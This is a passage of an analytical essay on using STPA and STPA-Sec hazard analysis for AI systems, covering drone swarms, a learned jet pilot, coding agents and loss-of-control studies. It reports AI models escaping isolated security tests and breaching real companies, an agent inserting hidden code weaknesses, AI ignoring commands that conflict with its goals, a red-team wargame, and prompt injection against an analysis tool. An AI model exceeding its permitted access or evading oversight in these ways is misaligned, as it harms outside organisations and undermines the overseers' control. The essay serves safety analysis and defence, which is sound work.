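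Qi and colleagues take the opposite approach with DeepSTPA, which divides the network into layers and adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. In the third step, it also splits the type "given" into commands that are wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed.

They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning network that estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The project's website has a second case, an object detector on an underwater vehicle. For the brake, entries from the development loops included "Incomplete reward function design", where a developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward and the trained brake then acts wrongly. Entries from the layers included a scanning window so large that the network loses detail,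 and a gap between the estimated and true values of the best action.

To deal with that gap, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replaying past experience, and more frequent rewards. This advice is reasonable for almost any reinforcement-learning project, but none of it includes a number that a tester could check. A wrong estimate causes bad commands but is not itself a command, so it seems to belong in the fourth step.

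The development loops look more useful, because they identify who could have prevented a fault. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another group's published analysis of an emergency brake, and rated it more comprehensive than STPA but also slower and more complex. These ratings are their own, and they did not measure whether the extra entries would prevent accidents. There is even less evidence about attacks, since only five of the 31 studies in their survey list security as a concern.

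### Contexts that have no definition in pixels

A guard can understand the condition "an unauthorised person is at the perimeter", but a vision model receives only an array of numbers, and nobody can write down which arrays show an unauthorised person. Even for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Similarly, no list of sentences covers every request that falls outside an agent's assigned task.

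The context tables in the third step work well for a train door because a sensor can determine whether the train is moving. For the swarm, the hardest part of the job is determining the value of "who is there", which the team has assigned to the learned component.

Staged intrusions avoid the problem because the testers know who is there regardless of what the image shows. The team then needs a list of conditions to cover. Five distances, 4 light levels, 5 kinds of weather and 6 postures make 600 combinations, and staging each one five times takes 3,000 trials.

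An attacker will look for something that isn't on the list, such as crawling under a tarpaulin. Somebody also has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a person with one hand on the fence is "at the perimeter", or whether an electrician whose pass expired yesterday is "unauthorised". An easy way to find such cases is to have two guards label the same scenes separately. If they disagree about 3% of the scenes, it makes little sense to require the model to be right 99.9% of the time until the owners have settled the disagreements.

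### "Must" and 3,000 successful trials

The constraint is that the swarm must detect intruders. Even if it detects the intruder in all 3,000 staged intrusions, that would not prove that it always will, and neither would any larger number of successes.

The trials do limit how often it is likely to fail. If the swarm misses a fraction *p* of intrusions, and the trials are independent, the probability of 3,000 trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

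*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the swarm misses none of the 3,000 test intrusions, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 0.1% of intrusions like those in the test. A single miss would raise that limit to about 0.16%. When there are no misses, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To show a rate of one in a million, the team would therefore need about 3 million trials without a miss, which is too many to stage at a fence.

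The trials have to be independent. If the team films ten intrusions and splits the footage into 3,000 frames, it has much closer to ten trials than 3,000, and ten successes show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

The larger problem is that the limit describes an average over the scenes in the test. Suppose that testers draw scenes at random, and that the swarm always misses one kind of scene, which makes up 1 in 5,000 of them. There is about a 55% chance that this scene never comes up in 3,000 trials and the swarm passes with a perfect score. The 0.1% limit is still correct, because the average miss rate is 0.02%. But an attacker who discovers the scene can use it every time, and the miss rate is then 100%. An adversarial patch designed after the test was never among the scenes. More trials of the same kind do not help, because the attacker does not pick scenes at random.

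The most practical approach is to treat enforceable constraints, accidental misses and attacks differently. Constraints that a run-time filter can enforce, such as the stopping distance, can stay absolute. For detection, the owners set an acceptable miss rate under stated conditions, which covers misses caused by fog, rain or chance. The team also assumes that a determined enough attacker can make the model miss, and asks what else would stop an intruder. STPA-Sec suits this approach well because its definition of a hazard already assumes a worst-case environment, and an attacker who chooses the model's inputs comes close to that.

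The team can also hire people to try to defeat the model, and report how long they needed and what they used. This shows how hard the model is to defeat deliberately, which random trials can't show, but it gives no upper limit on the failure rate. If the swarm is the only thing watching the fence and the base can't afford a second kind of sensor, the owners are accepting a risk that nobody can quantify.

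### When the controller changes after the analysis

The 3,000 trials apply to only one version of the model. If the developers retrain it on more pictures of fog, the count for the new version starts again at zero. They can replay recorded scenes with little effort, but if they also use those scenes to decide when the training is good enough, the scenes are no longer a fair test.

Rismani and colleagues treat such changes as a separate source of losses. Their guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), keeps the four steps of STPA and adds something to each:

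| Step | What PHASE adds |
|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Performance losses and social harms, such as lost privacy or autonomy, alongside deaths and damage; boundaries around the development and use of a model instead of around the model itself |
| Control structure | Datasets, safety filters and learning agents as parts of the diagram, with roles that can change from one setting to another |
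| Unsafe control actions | Three common sources to look for: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor communication between teams |
| Loss scenarios | Cases where retraining, updates or wider use change what the system can do, and the safeguards do not keep up |

PHASE was developed on the sepsis alarm, the insulin program and the text-to-image models that some artists use to draw video storyboards. The storyboard analysis counted reduced creativity and diversity as losses, which would be unusual in an analysis of a nuclear plant. The evidence behind the cases varies. For the sepsis alarm, the lead author relied on a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper. For insulin, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the storyboards she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

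Students on a graduate course also tried the guideline. But none of the three systems is an agent, and Rismani and colleagues accept that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions. They suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

Retraining a model invalidates only part of the analysis. The losses, hazards and constraints derived from the mission still hold, but anything that depends on measured behaviour, such as a miss rate or a wind limit, applies only to the model version that the team measured. If the record of each requirement includes the model version behind its evidence, a developer who releases a new version can list what needs testing again.

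Oversight measures can also go out of date. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found that when a company upgrades a model, these measures may still be suited to the old one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends regular audits and a mandatory procedure before any change, which are the usual remedies in other industries.

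This works less well for a model that continues to learn during operation, as the insulin program may do, because there is no fixed version to test. The designers can still set a maximum dose in the pump itself. They can also stop the learning at intervals and test the result, but once learning resumes, their evidence is about a slightly earlier version of the controller.

### Agents without a list of actions

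In the third step, an analyst can work through the list of commands in the swarm's tool server, but there is no such list for a general-purpose agent that writes and runs its own programs.

Carlucci and colleagues met this problem when they analysed a coding agent that works inside a company developing advanced AI. Their diagram gives the agent two control actions, writing code and executing shell commands. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer's operating system. It can list files, delete a database or send a program to another machine, so this one control action covers almost everything a computer can do. The main unsafe control action for shell commands is that the agent executes commands beyond the scope of its assigned task. This is correct but hard to apply, because it is unclear, for example, whether the task "fix the login page" includes changing the password database.

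Rismani and colleagues had a similar difficulty with image generators, which people can use for nearly anything. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they chose a narrower process in which an artist makes and publishes one storyboard. An analyst can examine how people control the prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish in that process. An organisation that knows what it will use a model for can narrow its analysis in the same way. The company that sells the model would need a separate analysis for each use, and would still miss the uses nobody had thought of.

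For agents, it is probably better to list what the agent can reach. It can write any program, but the program can open only the network connections that the machine allows, read only the files that its account may read, and spend only the money on its card. The team can go through this finite list with the same four types of unsafe control action. "Agent opens a connection to a system outside the test network" is much easier to work with than "agent exceeds the scope of its task".

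Even with the list, a permitted channel can carry almost any content. An agent allowed to email customers can send them a reply or the whole customer database. The team therefore also needs rules about the data, such as the labels that Doshi and colleagues proposed for tools.

### Loss of control as a test of scope

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied STPA to one of the hardest cases, loss of human control over frontier AI (the most advanced models). *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined an agent that helps with AI research and might insert hidden weaknesses into code, causing secrets to leak, while later work had a broader scope.

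*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* provides a table of causes that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step. The paper tries the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. It reports that the table was easy to use and that many of its rows applied, but this is not surprising because the people who tried the table had also written it.

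The detailed analysis covers a single control loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI. It leaves out collusion between AI agents in different systems. It also leaves out malicious people, which is a large omission for the purposes of STPA-Sec. It does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, although it lists wrong goals among the causes of loss. A valve that doesn't respond to a command is stuck, but an AI system might ignore a command because it conflicts with the system's goals. The fourth step of STPA covers this among the cases where the process receives a command and does not respond, but it is harder to find a constraint that would work.

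The paper leaves open whether the method would work for an AI far more capable than people. It suggests that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one might at least show the designers that they should not build it. That would be useful, but it depends on the designers noticing that their diagram is wrong. A diagram with a box labelled "human operator" above a box labelled "AI" looks the same whether or not the operator can control the AI.

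Carlucci and colleagues produced a more complete analysis of their coding agent, with 6 losses, 8 hazards, 24 constraints and 22 unsafe control actions. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance of it grouped them into about 30 general ones. The standard steps needed little adaptation. But the team worked from public documents about AI companies in general, so it could not confirm that any of the hazards exist in a real company. It also did not rank the hazards, because public sources contain no data on how often they occur.

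They also used FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which is used to find problems that arise from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. FRAM usually assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents, so they had to drop that assumption. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent or insider who works against the safeguards. STPA-Sec was designed to include such cases.

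One of the 24 constraints forbids the company to give the AI system problems outside its "validated operational profile", and requires it to define and enforce the boundaries of that profile. A validated operational profile is the range of tasks and conditions in which the system has been shown to work.

An inspector could verify this for a delivery drone by comparing its flight records with the limits in its profile, which might be daylight, winds up to 4.5 m/s and packages under 2 kg. For a coding agent, an inspector could check that the company had written a profile, and could ask two engineers whether each of 100 past tasks fell inside it. But a task can grow after the agent starts work. A small bug may turn out to come from the login system, and nobody knows this until the agent is halfway through the repair.

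As written, Carlucci and colleagues' constraint is a good heading for a set of requirements, but nobody could test it. It would be much easier to check if it specified the code the agent may change, the permissions the agent may hold and how long the agent may work before somebody reviews the result. The paper does not supply these limits, and could hardly have done so from public documents.

### Tests that reached real companies

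The method can be tried on a set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an isolated environment that belonged to an outside partner. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a "configuration error" had left them with internet access.

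In STPA terms, a wrong process model partly explains the breaches. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models operated on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation. They did roughly what the test required, but against real companies. Paganini's (2026) *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* reports that the three models behaved differently from one another when evidence appeared that the targets were real. Because their responses varied, there is little basis for relying on a model to stop by itself.

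The missing constraint applied to the environment, not the models: "The test environment must have no route to any system outside it." The tests were meant to be isolated, so everyone involved presumably wanted this, but nothing enforced it. An STPA-Sec analysis would very likely have included the constraint, because one of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues list for coding agents is an AI system having permissions its task does not require. Here the task was to attack a fictional company, which did not require internet access.

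The second step, modelling the control structure, might have helped more than the first. Two organisations ran these tests, and to model the control structure they would have had to decide which of them had to check the isolation before each test and what feedback would show that the isolation was working. Anthropic said afterwards that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

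The analysts would still have needed the right list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues use six losses, which all fall on the AI company and include loss of its secrets, reputation, revenue and legal standing. They leave harm to society to a separate, higher level of analysis. A team using their list would consider a break-in at another company only because it could bring the AI company a lawsuit or bad publicity. To identify the harm to the other company directly, the team would need to ask outsiders what they could lose.

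Testing alone would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have missed all six about 88% of the time. An engineer could have found the open connection in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from the test environment.

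Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that they did so through a previously unknown vulnerability. This case is different because somebody had tried to enforce the isolation. STPA-Sec would not have found the vulnerability, but it could have prompted a constraint for when prevention fails: "If a model reaches a system outside the test, the test must stop before the model can do anything there."

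All of this is hindsight, which makes any method look good. Nobody has published an STPA-Sec analysis of these tests that predates the incidents, and most security engineers would have written the isolation rule without one.

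## How well the analysis works in practice

The best evidence about a method comes from people who applied it before they knew what would go wrong, or who compared it with another method on the same system. The drone-swarm wargame is the most direct test of STPA-Sec on an AI-enabled system. Most of the other evidence concerns STPA for safety, with no attacker, and much of it comes from people who helped develop the method.

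### The wargame over the swarm

Walsh and colleagues wanted to know how well defenders could choose mitigations with STPA-Sec, and how far attackers could get despite them. They gave the attackers a modified form of the same method because Sinha (2025), at the same institute, had found that people who test generative AI systems by attacking them tend to concentrate on the model and neglect the rest of the system and the harm that could follow. The attackers picked the losses and hazards they wanted to cause, and looked for unsafe control actions in their own sketch of the swarm's likely design.

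Both teams listed the same four losses, and their hazards overlapped almost completely. The table uses the numbers from the swarm's hazard list.

| Attackers' hazard | Defenders' equivalent |
|---|---|
| Drone too close to other aircraft | H-1 |
| Drone too close to the ground or to objects | H-2 |
| Drone unable to collect and report mission data accurately | H-3, H-4 |
| Drone unable to protect mission data | H-5, H-6 |
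| Malicious actor gets physical access to a drone | H-7 |
| Drone becomes uncontrollable | None (added later as H-8) |

An uncontrollable drone is not an unusual danger, and at least four of the attackers' ideas could lead to one: jamming the radio, draining the battery, denying GPS so that a drone leaves its permitted area, and leaving it unable to navigate. The row for H-7 also has a smaller gap. The defenders worded it as an adversary capturing a drone, but a maintenance worker who plugs a cable into a parked drone has physical access without capturing it, so the attackers' wording covers insiders better.

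The attackers came up with 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the defenders' actual system, 11 were ones the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 succeeded at least partly. How poorly this reflects on the defence depends on how many of the successful attacks were unanticipated, which Walsh and colleagues do not report. If the defenders stopped nearly all of the ten attacks they had anticipated and lost mainly to the others, STPA-Sec would protect well against the threats it reveals, and the problem would be the threats it misses. If the anticipated attacks succeeded as often as the rest, the defenders would have understood the danger but chosen weak mitigations.

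The totals also include at least one guess. They class each of the 21 attacks as successful, partly successful or not successful, but the only outcome recorded for the attack with adversarial patches was a recommendation to test it in practice.

This was a single exercise, and the published account is a set of slides with the names of only 20 of the 21 attacks and no details of the teams' size or experience. A bigger weakness is that nobody defended the same swarm using another method, such as working through MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether anticipating 10 of the 21 attacks is a good result. Both teams also used STPA-Sec, so success by either could be counted as evidence for the method, and Walsh and colleagues do conclude that it helps both attackers and defenders.

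They also conclude that the method leads attackers to consider the system as a whole. The list of attacks fits this conclusion, since by a rough count only five of the 20 named attacks directly target a learned component, with methods such as injected prompts and adversarial patches. Others use wires too thin for the drones to see, mirrors that confuse a laser range sensor, or bad weather. But a team that had never heard of STPA might have thought of the same attacks if asked to defeat a drone swarm instead of a vision model.

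The exercise is more convincing as a check on an analysis than as a measure of the method. Comparing two independently written hazard lists takes little time, and here it revealed a hazard the defenders had missed, before anyone had built on their incomplete list.

### Eleven days on a learned pilot

The analysis of the XQ-58A, the uncrewed US Air Force jet, involved a real aircraft but no attacker. In July 2023, the 40th Flight Test Squadron flew it under the control of agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The agents received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects. They commanded the throttle, the roll rate and the load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls, in multiples of gravity). Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents.

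The testers already had several layers of protection, which Bowers and Thomas call the Autonomy Safety Sandbox:

- The aircraft's computer clipped each command to a permitted range, and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds.
- The agents had learned in simulation to stay within the limits, and disabled themselves if they exceeded them.
- The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time. The team had agreed limits for aborting a test, and a briefing covered what the agent might do wrong.

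Before the flights, the analysts used STPA to assess whether these layers could handle an agent that might do anything at any time. They spent four days training and analysing the aircraft alone, five days on more training and analysing the aircraft with its agents, and two days analysing the agents in more detail. They describe three findings.

The command limiters checked only the size of each command, so an agent could combine a hard pull with a fast roll, each within its own limit, even though airframes often tolerate less load while rolling. The limiters also did not store past commands, so they would not detect an agent rocking the aircraft from side to side in growing swings. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, which is closer to the run-time filter in Have Leash.

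The automatic disabling had a different problem, because its altitude and speed bounds were hard to change. The only way to find out whether it worked was to fly the aircraft to those limits. A safer test would set a temporary floor far above the ground and let the aircraft descend through it.

The remaining finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was on.

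All of these problems were in the conventionally designed equipment around the neural network. The analysts found them without knowing how the network made decisions, which is good evidence for treating a learned pilot as a black box. However, an analysis that treats the pilot this way cannot estimate how often an agent would attempt a dangerous manoeuvre.

By then the aircraft's design was fixed, so the team had to work around some of its problems with what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". Extra test procedures can compensate for a weak limiter, but they tend to be heavy-handed. Bowers and Thomas therefore mainly advise using STPA during design and involving testers early. They also recommend spending at least five days on a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with the test team, operators, system experts and, if possible, someone who knows STPA well. If ten people had attended all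 11 days, the analysis would have taken 110 person-days, which is probably modest for a project that flies a jet with an experimental pilot.

Bowers and Thomas conclude that STPA was effective at finding new test hazards and gaps. But they do not mention a second team using other methods to look for problems in the same aircraft, or say whether any of the three problems showed up in flight. An experienced pilot might well have pointed out the display problem without any formal analysis.

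A security analysis would also have to identify who could forge the altitude reading that disables the agent, or the signal that autonomy mode is on. The missing feedback would probably rank higher too, because a pilot who can't tell whether the agent is flying the aircraft also can't tell whether someone else is.

### Students, fault trees and failure modes

These two cases do not compare STPA with other methods. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares it with the two most common older ones, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In FMEA, they take each part in turn, list the ways it can fail and trace the effects.

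The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. They analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, so that no method was tested only on the easy system or only by the best group. For each method, the students had two hours of training and two hours for the analysis, and at the end each group agreed on one list of software safety requirements.

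| Average per group | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

The differences in effectiveness between STPA and each of the other methods were statistically significant (*p* = 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault trees), and so were the differences in time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most thorough method and the slowest. The extra time doesn't explain the whole difference in effectiveness, because STPA yielded about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and 45% more than fault trees.

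Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers that somebody found, but they had no list of right answers. Instead, they divided the number of requirements from one method by the number from all three, and the three averages add up to exactly 100%. That can happen only if a requirement that two groups both found was counted twice, or if no two groups ever found the same one, which is hard to believe. So the first row shows that STPA groups wrote more requirements, but it doesn't measure whether they found more of the important ones. The second row is better evidence because variety raises the score, but STPA's lead over FMEA is small.

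The comparison of effectiveness also rests on a small sample of nine lists, three for each method, because each group handed in one list per task. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, the systems were small, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have also built a software tool for STPA. They acknowledge the limits of a small group of students and planned to repeat the work with professionals.

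Flight testers MacCafferty and Bumgardner (2024) give a more qualified view in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*. They applied STPA to a remotely piloted, 1:8.5-scale model of an Airbus A320, converted to electric propulsion with motors spread across the aircraft. They compared the method with Test Hazards Analysis, the usual procedure for planning flight tests. With STPA, the testers learned more about the aircraft, had to work with the system's experts, and identified risks and mitigations that they might otherwise have missed. But the method took a lot of time to learn and apply, and they found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failure modes with it.

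That last drawback matters for security, because an analysis that is weak on specific failures will probably be weak on specific vulnerabilities too.

### Regulators and an engine controller

The largest collection of favourable evidence comes from civil aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, ICAO (the United Nations aviation agency), and the European and Brazilian regulators learned STPA in workshops. They applied it to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard safety process, then answered a survey.

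Respondents were very positive about STPA. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed, and all of them reported that STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most believed that it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but this answer is weak evidence because everyone already knew what those problems were.

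The systems had flaws that came to light only in operation, and the organisers did not reveal these until participants had finished their analyses. Withholding the flaws made this part of the design much better than a survey, and a proper test of whether people can use STPA to find hidden problems. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked. The study is less fair as a comparison with the standard process, because each system was chosen for having a flaw that process had missed. A fair comparison would also include flaws that the standard process had caught, to see whether STPA users miss any of them, and would count false alarms.

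Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the participants gave their own views rather than their agencies' positions, that nobody carried out a full certification project, and that success is limited without training and an experienced facilitator. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors.

In another case in the report, the analysis came before the accident. In 2014, Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of an engine control system for a large aircraft. The system had already passed the standard reviews and flown for two years. The analysis identified a single condition that could defeat several safeguards at once, plus 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the engineers made late changes to the design. The FAA had approved control systems with the same purpose on other aircraft without an STPA, and on two occasions such a system unexpectedly shut down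 both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the shutdowns happened exactly as predicted in the analysis, and that the changes made after the second one matched the solutions proposed there years earlier.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence for STPA, because hindsight can't have shaped a prediction made before the event. However, a list of 31 causes is more likely to contain the one that later occurs than a list of three. The shutdowns also happened on different aircraft, so somebody had to judge whether they matched the prediction, and the published account of the match relies heavily on Thomas's own later work.

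Thomas and Van Houdt also list about 60 uses of STPA in aviation, a few of them in security. In one from 2017, the aircraft maker Embraer and several Brazilian research institutions analysed a flight management system, the computer that handles an aircraft's route. Embraer proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with the industry's standard for aircraft cybersecurity, and got approval. So a manufacturer can use the method to meet a security obligation, although an authority's approval does not show that the analysis found the vulnerabilities an attacker would use.

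### A project that scored 12 out of 204

Published cases of a method are mostly successes, because people rarely write papers about analyses that produced nothing useful. Thomas and Young describe a case that was going badly. The US government had funded several years of STPA work on an information system in which a failure would have serious consequences. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the work was not producing what the sponsor expected. An audit was meant to help the government decide whether to continue the work, change its direction or pause it.

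The auditors read the team's plans and results, interviewed the people involved, and assessed the work against J3307, SAE's standard for STPA. They scored each of 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team's analysis scored 12 out of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but had not carried out most of its activities. Thomas and Young attribute this to the project having no experienced facilitator to control its scope and quality, no formal STPA training for the team, and no plan for reviews and participation. By contrast, they say the XQ-58A analysis took one or two weeks.

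The score is a little harsh, because SAE published the standard only in March 2025, after the project had begun. But the team could have used the *STPA Handbook* instead, which had been free to download since 2018 and describes much the same work.

Thomas and Young present the audit as a success for the standard. Without it, they write, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work" or blamed the engineers for the lack of progress. They may well be right about this project, but both have a stake in the methods. Young created STPA-Sec, Thomas co-developed STPA, and both advise organisations on using them. The remedies they propose are more training, expert facilitators and certified practitioners. An auditor with no stake in STPA might have reached the same conclusion, but would have been freer to ask whether the method suited the job.

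### What would count against the method

If every successful analysis counts as evidence for STPA and every failed one is judged to have been done badly, no result can count against the method. Other demanding methods have the same problem. Poor execution may still be the right explanation for a failure, since a team that skips most of the steps has not tested the method. But that explanation is informative only if someone could have judged the quality of the analysis without knowing how the project turned out.

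With J3307, an independent assessor could score a set of analyses before anybody knows which ones found serious problems. If the high-scoring analyses turn out no better than the low-scoring ones, following the method properly makes little difference. The existing audit can't show whether it does, because it covers only one project, which people already knew was in trouble. Nobody has published scores for a comparable group of successful projects, and some of those might also have skipped half of the activities.

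A direct comparison with other methods would also help. Specialists could plant or discover 20 serious weaknesses in a working design for an AI-enabled system and keep the list secret. Several trained teams would analyse the design with STPA-Sec, while several equally well-trained teams would use threat catalogues and attack trees, all with the same number of hours. Before opening the list, an assessor would exclude any analysis that did not meet the standard for its own method, so that poor execution could not explain the result. If the remaining STPA-Sec teams found no more of the serious weaknesses than the others, or found more but also raised far more false alarms, that would count against STPA-Sec.

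Thomas and Van Houdt write that a facilitator typically needs years of experience with large STPA projects, and that even many years of general familiarity do not make someone an expert. If talented engineers can work for years without such a facilitator and achieve almost nothing, the shortage of facilitators is a real drawback of STPA. A customer who can't hire one should perhaps choose a method that is less thorough but harder to get wrong.

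The Stuttgart experiment is hard to reconcile with this. Its students had two hours of training in STPA and no expert to lead them, yet they wrote more requirements with it than with the older methods. The train door they analysed may have been simple enough for beginners. Or beginners may easily produce a long list of requirements with STPA but need years of experience to know which ones matter.

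### Sorting thousands of requirements

Long lists of requirements are a problem even for experts. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an STPA of something as complex as helicopter operations or self-driving vehicles can yield up to a few thousand requirements. A review board that spends ten minutes on each of 3,000 requirements needs 500 hours, or more than 12 full working weeks. Most boards will not spend that long, so they may miss a requirement that would have prevented an accident.

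Chen and colleagues worked on this problem with the UK Civil Aviation Authority, in a study of electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. They divided the operation into five phases, from preparing regulations to landing, and drew a control structure for each. They ranked the unsafe control actions on five priority levels and looked for causes and requirements only for those in the top two. This still produced 432 requirements. Many were duplicates, because different causes often lead to the same remedy, and merging them left 202. Each merged requirement stayed linked to all its causes and unsafe control actions.

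To rank the requirements, experts scored each one on four factors with fixed weights:

| Factor | Weight | What scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mitigation | 0.40 | Removing the cause by design, as opposed to relying on signs or training |
| Regulation | 0.30 | No existing rule covers it |
| Time | 0.15 | Quick to implement |
| Cost | 0.15 | Cheap to implement |

Because experts disagree about the scores, a computer varied them by up to 10% in repeated simulations and recorded how each requirement's rank changed. Each requirement's final priority combines this result with the priority of the unsafe control action behind it. The work contributed to an official aviation authority publication that identifies more than 50 high-priority areas for new regulation.

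Merging duplicates is worthwhile, but the ranking is more debatable. Some requirements moved by more than five places between two runs of the simulation, and Chen and colleagues sensibly suggest reviewing those. The simulation does not help if all the experts share a mistaken belief, because varying a wrong score by 10% leaves it close to the wrong value.

A more serious problem is that a low rating from the experts can cancel out a high severity. In the published sample of 15 requirements, four had the highest value, 160, for the severity of the loss combined with the controller's influence. Multiplying this value by the experts' judgement of the unsafe control action gave one of the four a score of 148.89 and another 0.00. This may be acceptable for accidents if the experts really know what is unlikely, but an attacker could seek out and exploit a severe weakness that the experts had ranked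 at the bottom of the list.

For the swarm, it would be safer to sort the requirements by loss first. The team could review every requirement linked to loss of life, however unlikely the experts consider that loss, and use cost and time to prioritise the rest. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their scheme is universal, and they have tried it on only one case, which was about safety.

### Hazard analyses written by language models

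Writing out every combination of controller, command and type is tedious, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Judging the quality of the result is the hard part, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) is the most detailed attempt to do so yet.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a type unnoticed. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague constraints, invented standards and missing links. If they find errors, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer overrides the block and records a reason.

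The developers ran the tool with five language models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. With the same instructions, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers, so the choice of model affected the count much more than chance did. An engineer who sees only GPT-4o's list cannot tell that Claude Sonnet 4 would produce one four times as long. Newer models may do better.

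Much of the difference probably arises when the model draws the control structure, before the slots exist. Four times as many commands produce four times as many slots, and the software ensures that the model fills them all. The longer list is not necessarily better, since it may contain trivial entries that somebody has to read.

The developers also tested the tool on 20 requests they wrote to provoke bad analysis, for instance by prompting the model to invent a citation, express too much confidence or follow an instruction hidden in the system's description. Without added rules, the average score was 1.03 out of 2. With 21 rules written specifically for hazard analysis, it rose to 1.85, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. These results are useful to anyone building such a tool,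 although the developers wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme.

One of the developers' earlier results did not hold up. They had the tool analyse itself and counted how many of eight themes, such as keeping a log of every call to the model, appeared in the analysis. In the first trial, the count seemed to rise with stronger rules until all eight appeared. When they repeated the trial with the random settings fixed, the analysis contained six themes with no rules and three with the full set. Further runs suggested that most of the variation was noise. The developers deserve credit for reporting this, and it is a reason to be cautious about other claims for language-model tools that rest on a single run.

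No practising safety engineer has scored the tool's analyses, which is the biggest gap in its evaluation. The developers counted themes with a keyword search, and a language model that judged the same texts agreed with the search only moderately. They describe the tool as an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it. When the tool is used for STPA-Sec, the system's description may contain text written by an attacker, for example in a supplier's document. That text could cause the tool to leave out the very command that the attacker plans to exploit.

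Other researchers have tried to measure completeness more directly. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) presents a method called EVE, in which a language model extracts a system's components from a document several times. Software then combines the components with their possible unsafe actions, and further independent queries remove false entries. The paper uses STPA as a test case and reports recall, the share of the true unsafe control actions that the method finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are true. The Stuttgart experiment did not measure recall in this sense. Measuring it requires a reference list of the true unsafe control actions, but the paper notes that no structured dataset of STPA results exists in the literature.

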